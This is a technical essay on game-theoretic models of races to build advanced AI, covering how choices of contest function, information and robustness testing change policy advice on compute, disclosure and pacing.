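Each s stops at 1. In the last case the leader needs only enough recklessness to make overtaking unattractive, so a narrow lead means almost no safety. For e = 1, their formulas put the probability of disaster at:

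| μ | No knowledge | Own capability only | Everyone's capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, except when enmity and μ are both low. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, for instance, the risk is 56 per cent under private knowledge and 42 per cent under public knowledge.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep nearly all of this model for two states, including the scores and the enmity. They replace the rule that the highest score wins with the logistic difference form, and call its sensitivity m the decisiveness of the race. At low m the outcome is mostly luck. As m grows without limit, the highest score becomes certain to win, and they prove that the states' strategies and payoffs converge to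 those in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

With public knowledge, there is provably exactly one pure equilibrium for every m above zero, but no formula gives it at finite m, so it has to be computed numerically. For μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and less dangerous when m is below 6. Having no knowledge is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

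The reason is easiest to see for two states of equal capability who know that they are equal. Each chooses s = 2/(e·m), up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.9:

| Decisiveness m | Safety level of equal rivals |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | 1 |
| 6 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.11 |
| no limit | 0 |

When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from equal rivals. They quickly become more careful as the race gets noisier (as m falls), because a small sacrifice of safety no longer secures victory. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak states that win. A weak state doesn't know how close its rival is, so it has less reason to change its behaviour as m falls, and safety improves more slowly.

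The disagreement therefore comes from the contest function. The newer model also allows the loser to cause harm, with the loser's safety counting for up to half of the overall risk, but Emery-Xu and colleagues obtain their reversal even when only the winner can cause harm. Allowing the loser to cause harm raises the probability of disaster under all three information conditions, because states benefit less from their own precautions and more of the risk comes from the likely loser, who is usually less careful.

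The switch at m = 6 comes from an example in which private and public knowledge are almost equally dangerous when the highest score always wins. For μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49.5 per cent in both cases. At e = 1 and μ = 4, public knowledge is almost three times as dangerous as private knowledge under the same formulas. The switching point probably differs a good deal between races, so a policymaker who applied "below 6, publish" as a general rule would be relying on a number from one example.

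Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend disclosure early in a race, when progress is uncertain, and secrecy near the end, when it is clear how extra effort leads to victory. In their model, decisiveness is fixed and known to all, but they acknowledge that it may change as a race proceeds and that states may disagree about it.

Their method is worth copying. They built a family of contest functions that contains the older formula as a limit, so researchers can study the choice of formula by varying one number, m. This works only when someone has found a family that includes both candidate formulas. For example, no value of m in their model gives the lottery contest applied to the same scores.

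### More compute, safer or riskier

Jensen et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al. both find that giving developers more compute can make a race either safer or riskier. In Jensen et al.'s model, with identical players, the direction of the effect depends on whether θ exceeds α/β and not on the number of players.

In the second model, each firm divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. More resources per firm always make artificial general intelligence arrive sooner, but whether they raise or lower the probability of catastrophe, given that some firm develops the technology, depends on the number of firms. The effect changes sign at the critical market size, above which firms race for a prize with negative expected value.

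Dziuda, one of the three, explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, why firms would race for something with negative value. A catastrophe caused by a rival hurts a firm even if that firm stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win. The article adds that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then increase both safety and capability. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

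Put together, the two models agree in some situations and conflict in others about what more compute does:

| | θ below α/β | θ above α/β |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | both: safer | Jensen and colleagues: riskier; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: safer |
| Many firms | Jensen and colleagues: safer; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: riskier | both: riskier |

A government with three leading developers and a technology that gets harder to control as it improves would be in the top right cell, and would get opposite advice from the two models on whether to restrict chips. Running either model with more parameter values would not resolve the disagreement, because each model leaves out the quantity that determines the other's answer.

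The models may disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Jensen and colleagues measure the probability that no disaster happens in a race where everyone moves once. The other model separates how soon the technology arrives from how dangerous it is on arrival, and a government might reasonably care about both. In the first model, a policy can change the price of compute but players can still buy as much as they like, which resembles a chip tax. The second gives each firm a fixed stock of compute, and reducing that stock resembles an export quota.

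The effect of competition also depends on what firms can do in the model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know only their own capability and enmity is 0.5, the risk is higher with five teams than with two at μ = 1 (72 per cent against 56) but slightly lower at μ = 4 (4.0 per cent against 4.7). Five teams can be safer because a team takes risks only when it is weak, and the best of five is seldom weak.

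In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms choose when to deploy. Competition can then make them deploy too early, to get the advantage of being first, or too late, because each wants to learn from its rivals' experiments. A model in which everyone moves once cannot produce that delay.

### What evidence could choose between the formulas

A contest function makes an assumption about how luck combines with effort, and researchers can investigate that assumption. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) collects the derivations. If each player's performance is effort plus a random amount, and the highest performance wins, the result is a difference form. One particular distribution of luck gives the logistic function, and the bell curve gives a close relative called the probit. If luck instead multiplies effort, and follows another particular distribution,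 the result is the ratio form.

The difference form, which applies a logistic function to the gap in effort, becomes the ratio form when effort is measured on a logarithmic scale. Whether AI developers compete by ratio or by difference therefore depends partly on how effort is measured. For example, if benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of compute and the gap in scores decides the race, then the ratio of compute also decides it.

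Data from other contests have not settled the matter. Jia and colleagues note that researchers rarely observe effort, so they use stand-ins such as casualties in civil wars or the number of soldiers in battles. They also note that effort changes during a contest, since teams ease off when they are far ahead. For a study of basketball, Jia excluded games in which one side led by 20 points or more after the third quarter, and all games after the end of March, when some teams already knew their final standing.

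Even with good data, the formulas are hard to tell apart. Two studies in the 1960s compared the logistic and probit functions. One favoured the probit on three data sets, and the other favoured the logistic on six. A later survey concluded that distinguishing them would take an unrealistic amount of data. A comparison using the 1986 season of baseball's National League also found little difference. Jia and colleagues describe the ratio, logistic and probit forms as practically indistinguishable with data.

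This result is less reassuring than it may seem, because formulas that fit the same wins and losses may still have different policy implications, as the two contests with identical equilibria at c = 1 did. Evidence on how spending responds to the price of compute would be more useful. In the quadratic example, when compute gets more expensive, developers' spending on it stays the same under the ratio form and falls under the difference form. A sudden change in chip prices or export rules could in principle provide a test, but in practice the value that developers place on winning changes at the same time, and the two effects would be difficult to separate.

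Contests with three or more players allow another test. Both the ratio and the logistic form imply that the odds between two players depend only on those two players' efforts. Jia and colleagues report that some studies find this does not hold in real contests. In an AI race, for example, it would not hold if a new open model took customers mainly from the cheaper of two established laboratories.

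Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest gauging decisiveness by how confident participants sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had fallen enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take, and secrecy and spending rose. This is suggestive, but it is one case, and the war had changed in the meantime. Such evidence might show that m is rising, but it cannot show whether m is above or below 6.

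The right risk formula depends partly on how accidents happen. The winner-only formula is reasonable if systems mostly do harm after a clear leader deploys them widely. The independent formula is closer if systems can do harm during testing, or if the runner-up also deploys. The right formula may be somewhere between the two, in which case a model needs a weight like the loser's share in Emery-Xu and colleagues, for which there is no estimate.

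There is even less evidence on the effect of safety spending. The power law for safety in the model of Jensen and colleagues rests on a few benchmarks. One study they cite found that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve similarly with size. That study measured behaviour in tests, but s in their model is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and nobody has observed how those odds change with spending. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the rate of disaster rises at a constant or slowing pace as capability moves further above the safety threshold. Their theorems, as proved, do not cover a rate that rises at an accelerating pace.

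The most detailed recent model, by Gan, also has to assume its safety figures. Gan sets the safety share of each laboratory's resources at 5 per cent. The disaster probabilities come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and outside risk assessment with a government cap reduces this to about 40 per cent. Gan also reports a milder case, with figures of 25 and 10 per cent, and states that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

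## What agreement across many model runs shows

Modellers who have to assume some of their numbers, as Gan does, usually rerun the model with other numbers and call the conclusion robust if it stays the same. But "robust" can refer to three different tests, and a conclusion can pass one and fail the others.

### Three kinds of robustness

| Robust to | What the researcher changes | What a pass supports |
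|---|---|---|
| parameters | the numbers in the formulas | the conclusion does not hinge on one set of numbers, within the range tried |
| the solver | the starting guess, step size, tolerance or algorithm | the conclusion belongs to the model and not to the program |
| the model's structure | the formulas and assumptions themselves | the conclusion does not come from one particular formula |

A result can hold across parameter values and still depend on the choice of model. In the quadratic contest of the previous section, doubling the cost had the same effect at every value of m, but that effect changed with the contest function. Tightening the tolerance does not remove the false equilibrium in the contest with r = 3, and many different starting guesses still lead to it. A conclusion that passed all three tests could still be wrong about AI developers, because every model in the comparison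 might share the same mistake.

### Accepting a claim because every test point agrees

Jensen and colleagues write that their model is too complex for them to prove more than trivial claims about it. They support their four claims with a numerical procedure instead:

1. State a hypothesis of the form "whenever the parameters lie in this set, this proposition holds".
2. Choose a finite number of test points from the set.
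3. Solve for the equilibrium at each point and check the proposition there.
4. If it holds at every point, accept the hypothesis as a claim.

They describe their test points as reasonably exhaustive, with a focus on "intuitively likely regions of the parameter space", and admit that computing time and their own judgement limited the choice. They call their claims robust observations about the model's behaviour, not strict mathematical results. This is a fair description, but how robust the claims are to parameters depends on how many points they tried and how they chose them. Their account of the procedure gives neither the number of points nor the ranges.

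### What a thousand random draws can show

Random draws would allow a definite statement. Suppose a claim fails on a share f of the parameter space. One random draw then passes with probability 1 − f, and N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − f)^N. To find the largest f that could plausibly go unnoticed, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − f)^N = 0.05, so N × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 = −3.00

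For small f, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, which gives f = 3/N. If N draws produce no failure, a researcher can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the claim fails on less than about 3/N of the space. That is 3 per cent after 100 draws and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. (The earlier calculation about random starting guesses used the same arithmetic.)

The formula does not depend on the number of parameters, which gives random draws a big advantage over a grid. A grid with five values for each of seven parameters needs 78,125 runs, and all of them would miss a failing region between neighbouring grid values.

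The 95 per cent means that if the claim failed on 0.3 per cent of the space or more, at least 95 out of 100 such tests would find a failure. It does not mean that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true, or only a 0.3 per cent chance of failing in the real race. The real race is one point in the space, and the bound applies to it only to the extent that the draws reflect what the researcher believes about the real values.

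Draws that only roughly match the researcher's beliefs can still give a weaker bound. If those beliefs give no region of values more than ten times the probability that the draws gave it, the chance that the claim fails at the real values is at most ten times 0.3 per cent, or 3 per cent.

### How the guarantee disappears

Take a claim about the contest in which effort counts as x^r: with two, three or four identical laboratories and r between 0.5 and 2, it is a Nash equilibrium for each to spend (n − 1)r/n². The claim is false whenever r is above n/(n − 1), because a laboratory then does better by quitting. If each number of laboratories is equally likely, and so is every value of r in the range, the claim fails on 26 per cent of the space. Just ten random draws would expose it 95 per cent of the time, but other tests miss it completely:

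| Test | Failures found |
|---|---|
| r = 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25, each with 2, 3 and 4 laboratories | 0 of 12 |
| 1,000 random draws with r between 0.5 and 1.25 | 0 |
| 1,000 random draws with r between 0.5 and 2, checking only small changes in spending | 0 |
| 1,000 random draws with r between 0.5 and 2, checking every level of spending | about 260 |

The twelve hand-picked points look like a sensible selection, and the claim holds at all of them. They can't be used to calculate a bound, however, because nothing connects the points the researcher chose to the ones left out.

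The draws from the narrow range give a valid bound only for r up to 1.25. The first failures occur at r = 1.33, with four laboratories.

In the third test the sampling is perfect and the error comes from the program, which tries only small changes. The symmetric point is a local equilibrium throughout the range, so the program misses every failure. The 0.3 per cent bound then applies to the share of the space where the program would report a failure, which is zero.

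All the runs of Jensen and colleagues depend on one solver in the same way, so extra test points would not expose its errors.

Some claims are also worded so that no finite set of test points can refute them. Their second claim is that a large enough discount brings the chance of a safe outcome as close to 1 as one likes, and their fourth is that a certain subsidy is better if the players' beliefs differ by enough. If a test point fails, the discount or the difference in beliefs may not have been large enough.

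A false claim of this kind can look true. In the base case with θ = 0, the rival's limited budget caps the chance of a safe outcome, as the first section showed. For A = 100, α = 0.5, d = 1 and a price of 1, the cap is 0.993, which looks just like convergence to 1 on a chart.

Jensen and colleagues also used the solver both to find their claims and to verify them. That is sensible as long as the verification uses new points, because a claim reworded to exclude a failure is bound to pass when tested again on the same points.

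These weaknesses are mostly easy to repair, since Jensen and colleagues have published their code. Anyone could draw the points at random from a distribution concentrated on the values that seem likely, which would keep the focus on those values and restore the 3/N bound. The solver would still need a separate check.

### Changing one input at a time

Many modellers vary one input at a time while keeping the others at a baseline. This is easy to explain, but it can miss effects that appear only when two inputs change together.

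In the race model, the price of compute r acts on identical players only by multiplying the productivity of safety work by r^(θβ − α). With α = β = 0.5, the multiplier is:

| | Price 0.25 | Price 1 | Price 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| θ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| θ = 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

A researcher who starts from the centre of the table and changes only the price, or only θ, finds a multiplier of 1 every time. Changing both can double or halve the multiplier, so the researcher could wrongly conclude from these runs that neither input matters. Jensen and colleagues avoid this mistake by plotting the effect of the price at several values of θ.

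Changing two parameters together can also eliminate an equilibrium that remains when either changes alone. In the contest where effort counts as x^r, a symmetric equilibrium exists for two laboratories and r = 1. It still exists if the number of laboratories rises to five or if r rises to 1.5, but not if both change.

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together, usually with random draws, and then works out how much of the variation in the output comes from each. Its most common form splits up the variance. For an output Y and an input Xᵢ it calculates two shares:

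- The first-order share is the variance of the average of Y at each value of Xᵢ, divided by the total variance of Y. It measures what Xᵢ does alone.
- The total share is the variance that would remain, on average, if every input except Xᵢ were known, divided by the total variance. It includes every interaction that involves Xᵢ.

On a logarithmic scale, a doubling of the multiplier in the table above counts as +1 and a halving as −1, so every row and column averages zero. The first-order share is therefore zero for both the price and θ, while the total share is 100 per cent for both. A large gap between the two shares indicates an interaction.

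The gap between the methods widens as inputs are added. If each input's range is scaled to the same length, the points reached by changing one input at a time all lie inside a sphere that just touches the sides of the box of possible values. With two inputs, the sphere is a circle that covers 79 per cent of a square. The race model has seven parameters when the players are identical, and with seven inputs the sphere fills less than 4 per cent of the box.

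A common sampling scheme for estimating both shares requires solving the model k + 2 times for each of M base draws, where k is the number of inputs. With seven inputs and 1,000 base draws, that is 9,000 runs. This is practical for a model that a laptop solves in a second, but not for one that takes an hour.

The variance shares from a global sensitivity analysis depend on the ranges the researcher chose, and an input with a small share may still reverse the sign of a small policy effect. The analysis also keeps the formulas fixed unless the researcher makes the choice of formula an input, for example by drawing at random whether every player or only the winner can cause a disaster. Doing so tests some robustness to the model's structure, but only across the alternatives that somebody has written down.

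### The case for trusting agreement between models

Researchers have long compared models with different formulas and trusted what they have in common. The best-known argument for doing so comes from the biologist Richard Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Levins pointed out that a faithful model of living populations might need 100 equations and hundreds of measured parameters, and that nobody could solve it or make sense of the answer. Every usable model therefore simplifies. Levins proposed to treat the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a result on which the models agree a robust theorem.

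Levins's example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. One model had two kinds of habitat, and another had a continuous range. Both ignored genetics, so Levins added a third model with an explicit gene, and it gave a similar result.

Laid out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Every model contains simplifications that are false.
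2. A result from one model may therefore come from a simplification.
3. Several models share a core assumption and differ in their simplifications.
4. They all give the same result.
5. So the result probably comes from the core.
6. The core is roughly true of the real system.
7. So the result probably holds there.

Levins also described a case in which agreement between models was misleading. In two population models, species with a high growth rate had smaller populations on average. But both models had an unintended feature in which a high growth rate speeds up the fall of an overcrowded population as well as the recovery of a small one. Adding a term for losses to predators reverses the result in the simpler model.

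Race models can agree for the same kind of reason, as the quadratic contests with different values of m did.

### The objection that agreement is not evidence

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) argued that agreement between models cannot support a result in the way that observation does. They reasoned that if researchers know that one of the models is true, but not which one, any result that all of them imply must be true. If researchers know that all the models are false, or do not know whether any is true, the agreement may reflect only what the models have in common.

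The logic is correct, and it applies to AI race models, all of which are clearly false. Nobody thinks that laboratories choose their spending once, all at the same time, for a prize of fixed size. So a government cannot treat a result as established just because four race models share it.

Orzack and Sober also argued that when two models fit the data well and share a result, the data have not tested that result if researchers would have kept believing it whatever the data had been. This hardly matters yet for race models, because nobody has fitted them to the behaviour of AI companies.

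### A narrower defence

Two replies concede that agreement doesn't prove a result and defend a weaker claim. Weisberg (2005) argues in *Robustness Analysis* that agreement uncovers a conditional statement: other things being equal, a system with the core structure will show the result.

In Weisberg's example, a pesticide kills both a pest and its predators. In the simplest model, the average number of predators per prey is r × b / m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, and b the rate at which they turn prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls. It still falls when the modeller adds a limit on prey numbers or on how much each predator can eat, although these changes remove other features of the model, such as its endless regular cycles.

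On Weisberg's account, comparing models identifies such statements but does not confirm them. Confidence in them comes from the modeling framework's record of describing such systems correctly. To apply one to a real case, a researcher must also show that the core structure is present and that nothing else interferes.

Population biologists have checked their equations against animals and plants for a century. Game theory has also been tested, in auctions and laboratory contests, but not on races to build a dangerous technology, so those tests justify less confidence in race models.

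Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, answer Orzack and Sober directly. The three situations leave out the usual one, they argue, in which every model is false as a whole but some of its parts are true. They sort a model's assumptions into three types, which can be applied to the race model of Jensen and colleagues:

| Type | Purpose | In the race model |
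|---|---|---|
| substantial | describes the mechanism the modeller cares about | a disaster hurts everyone; better performance wins; safety costs money |
| Galilean | leaves out other influences on purpose | no entry or exit; compute is the only input |
| tractability | makes the mathematics possible | the exact lottery formula; safety as odds, s / (1 + s) |

If a result still holds when modellers replace one tractability assumption with another, it probably does not depend on either. Kuorikoski and colleagues illustrate this with models of why industry clusters in certain regions. The first model assumed that part of each shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg. A later one made transport costs rise steadily and changed the formula for consumer preferences. The models are unrealistic in different ways, but both predict clustering when transport is cheap, firms have market power and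 large factories are more efficient.

This defence supports only the claim that the result comes from the core. Showing that the core is true requires separate evidence, and Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that agreement has no value if the core has no empirical merit.

When a result changes because a formula changes, either the formula is producing an artefact or the modeller has found a feature of the world that matters. The contest function in a race model seems closer to the second case, since it determines whether a compute tax reduces spending.

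### Are the models independent?

The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied in 2011 with two arguments, which *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2012) quotes and answers. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argued first that some false assumptions remain in every version of a model, so agreement between versions cannot establish that the core causes the result. Their second argument was that models are seldom independent, because modellers take their assumptions from the same toolbox and may choose the ones that deliver the result they want. They concluded that comparing models helps researchers to discover hypotheses, not to confirm them.

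Kuorikoski and colleagues respond that every model keeps some false assumptions, so the first argument would rule out learning about causes from any model. They answer the second by arguing that rival researchers have good reason to overturn one another's results, which counteracts the bias. They partly share the worry about a common framework that nobody questions.

In AI race modelling, there is a serious worry that the models are not independent, so agreement among them counts for less than the number of papers suggests. Jensen and colleagues place their model in a growing literature that follows the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and Emery-Xu and colleagues keep nearly all of the Armstrong model. The papers also share authors. Trager co-wrote the models by Emery-Xu, Jensen and Stafford and their colleagues, and Emery-Xu co-wrote the first two. However, the group does not appear to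 be protecting a result, since Emery-Xu and colleagues overturned a finding of the Armstrong model.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, raises a more basic objection. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person on them very probably weighs 300 pounds, because the weight causes every reading and it would be a strange coincidence if all the scales were wrong by the same amount. A model's output has no such causal link to the world. It follows from the model's assumptions, whatever the world is like.

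Harris also shows that rival formulas are not probabilistically independent. Suppose a researcher is sure that a result is true and thinks that at most one of two formulas describes the system adequately. If the first formula gives the result, the researcher has more reason to think it adequate, so less reason to trust the second and to expect it to give the result too. The ratio and difference forms of a contest could be related in this way, so a researcher cannot multiply probabilities as if the two were independent measurements.

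The debate has since moved to how much agreement can add. Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* responds to a 2025 paper by McLoone, Orzack and Sober, who argue that whether a model implies a result is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from the derivation. Lehtinen replies that real modellers do learn from it. They do not know which assumptions matter before they do the mathematics, and deriving the result without one assumption shows that it was not needed. But Lehtinen claims only that this should raise confidence in the link between the core assumptions and the result, perhaps from very low to slightly less low.

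Observations can then support forecasts indirectly. Climate models reproduce the warming of about 1 °C that has already happened, but not if the modeller leaves out carbon dioxide. If forecasts of future warming depend on the same parts of the models, the past record supports those forecasts too.

Race models have little evidence of this kind. In Millner and Pratt's experiment, people spent close to what the lottery contest predicts. But the experimenters had imposed the lottery formula, so the result supports the theory of how people respond to such a contest, not the formula as a description of AI. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's idealised race did not behave as the four-strategy model predicted.

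### A result that needs no agreement

If players in an AI race benefit from each other's safety spending, all of them could be better off if each spent slightly more than at equilibrium. This conclusion has stronger support than a count of models that agree. At an equilibrium, each player has already chosen the spending that maximizes its own payoff, so spending slightly more barely lowers that payoff, while the other players gain. The argument assumes smooth payoffs and choices away from the edge of their range, but it doesn't depend on a particular contest function, exponent or risk formula.

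Computed examples are consistent with this. In Gan's model, laboratories move much faster than they would under the common rule that maximises their joint payoff. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium is an exception only because its firms never exceed the safety threshold, so extra caution would not prevent any disasters.

This result justifies concern about races and suggests that binding safety agreements could help every party. It does not show whether to tax compute, whom to subsidise or when to publish capabilities, because those answers change with the contest function, the risk formula or the information that players have, as the previous section showed. A government that heard only that the models' results agree might not realise that the agreement does not cover the decision it has to make.

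### Insight and advice

A modeller may object that this much checking is excessive for simple models, which are meant to sharpen intuition. Levins, too, cared more about the direction of an effect than its exact size. On this view, a race model is like a thought experiment and does not need a sensitivity analysis.

The objection is right about claims that something can happen. One example, without a parameter sweep, is enough to show that a modest subsidy *can* make a race more dangerous, because it refutes the belief that subsidies to careful laboratories always help. But the example must be a real equilibrium, so the solver still has to be checked. Millner and Pratt, for instance, drew a wrong conclusion from a false equilibrium.

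Jensen and colleagues say they built their model to provide policy recommendations for third parties concerned about the risks of competition. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise states on when to disclose their capabilities, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors. When a model is used to support advice like this, readers need to know how often its conclusion holds, not just that it can, and whether it still holds under other plausible formulas.

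Jensen and colleagues write in their abstract that subsidising a much more safety-conscious player is "typically" better, and that subsidising a somewhat more safety-conscious one "often" decreases safety. Both words describe a share of cases, so they have a meaning only once a researcher specifies which cases count and how likely each one is. Hand-picked test points don't determine either. The paper's warning that intuitions drawn from extreme cases should not govern decisions about moderate ones is easier to defend.

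## Checks to make before drawing a policy conclusion

Policymakers already receive advice drawn from race models. One of these models is small enough to check by hand, and changing a single assumption alters what it implies about cooperation.

### RAND's neutral model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon offer policymakers what they call a "mathematically neutral" model of two countries, such as the United States and China, that both want to reach artificial general intelligence first.

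Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. One country finishes first and receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the country at the baseline pace finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

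Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore adds (0.5 − x) × (A − B) to a country's expected prize, and costs it c. Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the gain is 2:

| | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate while the rival chooses baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Choose baseline while the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

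With c = 1, each player gets a higher payoff from accelerating whatever the rival does, although both would prefer mutual caution to mutual acceleration. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. With c = 3, each player's best reply is to match the rival, so mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will race as long as they think the advantage of being first outweighs the risk. If they come to agree that the risk is greater, cooperation becomes possible, but only if they can share information and verify that the other side is keeping its word. The table supports the point about verification, because at c = 3 caution is the better choice only if the probability that the rival will be cautious is above two thirds, which is the gain of 2 divided by c.

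They also write that in every game they analysed, a country will want to accelerate if it expects its rival to. This result comes from the cost rule. Once the rival has accelerated, c is due in full, so a country's own restraint saves nothing, however large c is. Other rules are at least as plausible:

| Rule for the shared cost | Only racing is an equilibrium | Racing and restraint both are | Only restraint is |
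|---|---|---|---|
| Either country accelerates (RAND) | c below 2 | c above 2 | never |
| An accelerating country gets there first | c below 2.67 | c from 2.67 to 8 | c above 8 |
| Either accelerates, and the cost doubles if both do | c below 2 | never | c above 2 |

Under RAND's rule, a country never holds back alone, however great the danger, but under either of the other two rules it does if the danger is large enough. In the last row, there is no trust problem for verification to solve.

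A second conclusion, that restraint is an equilibrium when the risk exceeds the first-mover gain, depends on what countries earn before artificial general intelligence arrives. In a longer version of the game, it may arrive in any round, and until then countries earn something from ordinary progress. Suppose the chance of arrival is 10 per cent per round and c = 3. If a country that accelerates alone earns just 0.12 more per round than it would under mutual caution, restraint is no longer an equilibrium between countries that commit to one pace, even though the risk still exceeds the first-mover gain. Nobody has measured how much more a country earns per round by accelerating alone.

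Abraham and colleagues list eleven assumptions that could change the game, including one about what happens when both countries accelerate. The list is a better guide for readers than the word "neutral", because the model leaves the size of c open but its rule for c largely determines what effect a large c can have.

RAND has since published a different game between the same two countries. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

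### Race models in the argument over slowing down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories write that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, which is the premise of most race models. Game-theoretic models and arguments soon followed. Fudenberg and Koh wrote their paper after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing in September.

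Commentators also use game theory without computing anything. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends pauses that a company would end if its rivals did not join, and adds that such a plan requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence informed by game theory, which they seldom do. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) compares competition over AI to a stag hunt, a game with one cooperative equilibrium and one in which everybody acts alone, and recommends the cooperative one. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. The result is more conditional in Roussel and colleagues' model, where restraint is stable if states see losing control as bad enough, but a race is the only stable outcome in another region.

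Gan uses a computed model to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is a voluntary commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because it leaves each laboratory's gain from speeding up unchanged. This follows almost directly from the model's set-up, because laboratories choose only the share of compute that goes to research, which the accord does not limit. An audit that delayed a risky training run would slow a laboratory down, but the model leaves out this effect, and Gan notes that the analysis does not measure how well the accord's oversight works.

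Gan's finding about the cause of racing is more fragile. Racing laboratories face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a common rule on research shares lowers it to 6 per cent. The gap arises because laboratories compete for a commercial prize and because each counts only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap if it is done first, but 39 per cent if it is done second. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the two figures are 69 and 20 per cent. Gan reports all four figures, but a briefing that quoted only the first would make the contest look like nearly the whole problem.

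The models also disagree about what happens if one laboratory slows down alone. According to UChicago Harris, the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows that if one company can credibly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model with three laboratories, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what a laboratory keeps without winning it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline the ratio is exactly three, so rivals do not respond to a small slowdown. If one laboratory cuts its research almost to nothing, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

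### Six checks in order

Before running any check, the researcher should state the claim specifically enough that a numerical result could refute it. The claim should name the outcome, its unit, the size of the policy and the range of conditions it covers. "A subsidy intensifies the race" is too vague, because a subsidy can raise the amount of compute companies use while lowering the amount they spend on it.

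The costs below are rough guesses for a model with a few players and a few choices each.

1. Look for a proof that an equilibrium exists and that there is only one. A proof can settle in an hour what no number of runs can, though finding one for a new model may take weeks. Its premises must hold for the numbers actually used. Gan's ranking of the regimes assumes that the benefit of one more month of delay grows as laboratories put more into research, and Gan reports calibrations where this fails.
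2. Search each player's whole range of choices for a profitable deviation, and publish the exploitability. This catches false equilibria and takes minutes of computing. It caught one for Gan, who had fitted the strength of the contest so that laboratories would put half their compute into research. When the period to be crossed lasted only nine months instead of 18, the fitted point was a minimum of a laboratory's payoff. A laboratory would have done better by slowing almost to a stop or by racing at the limit.
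3. Change the starting guess, the order in which players move and the damping. An afternoon of runs exposes cycles and some second equilibria. It will not find an equilibrium that repels the iteration.
4. Sweep the uncertain parameters, upwards and then downwards, and several at a time. This catches reversals and jumps between equilibria, and costs anything from an hour to several days of computing. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated competition between two economies with thousands of parameter sets and describes the resulting patterns as robust. The draws do not test the assumption that the AI works reliably and stays under control, and Sytsma says that the findings are conditional on it.
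5. Change the formulas one at a time, and refit each version so that it starts from the same situation. This takes days, because the earlier checks must run again for every version. If adding a laboratory leaves total danger at a given research share the same, Gan's laboratories race harder as their number grows. If each laboratory instead carries a fixed danger of its own, the contest pushes hardest when there are three of them, and research shares can fall as more join. Total risk still rose in the cases Gan computed.
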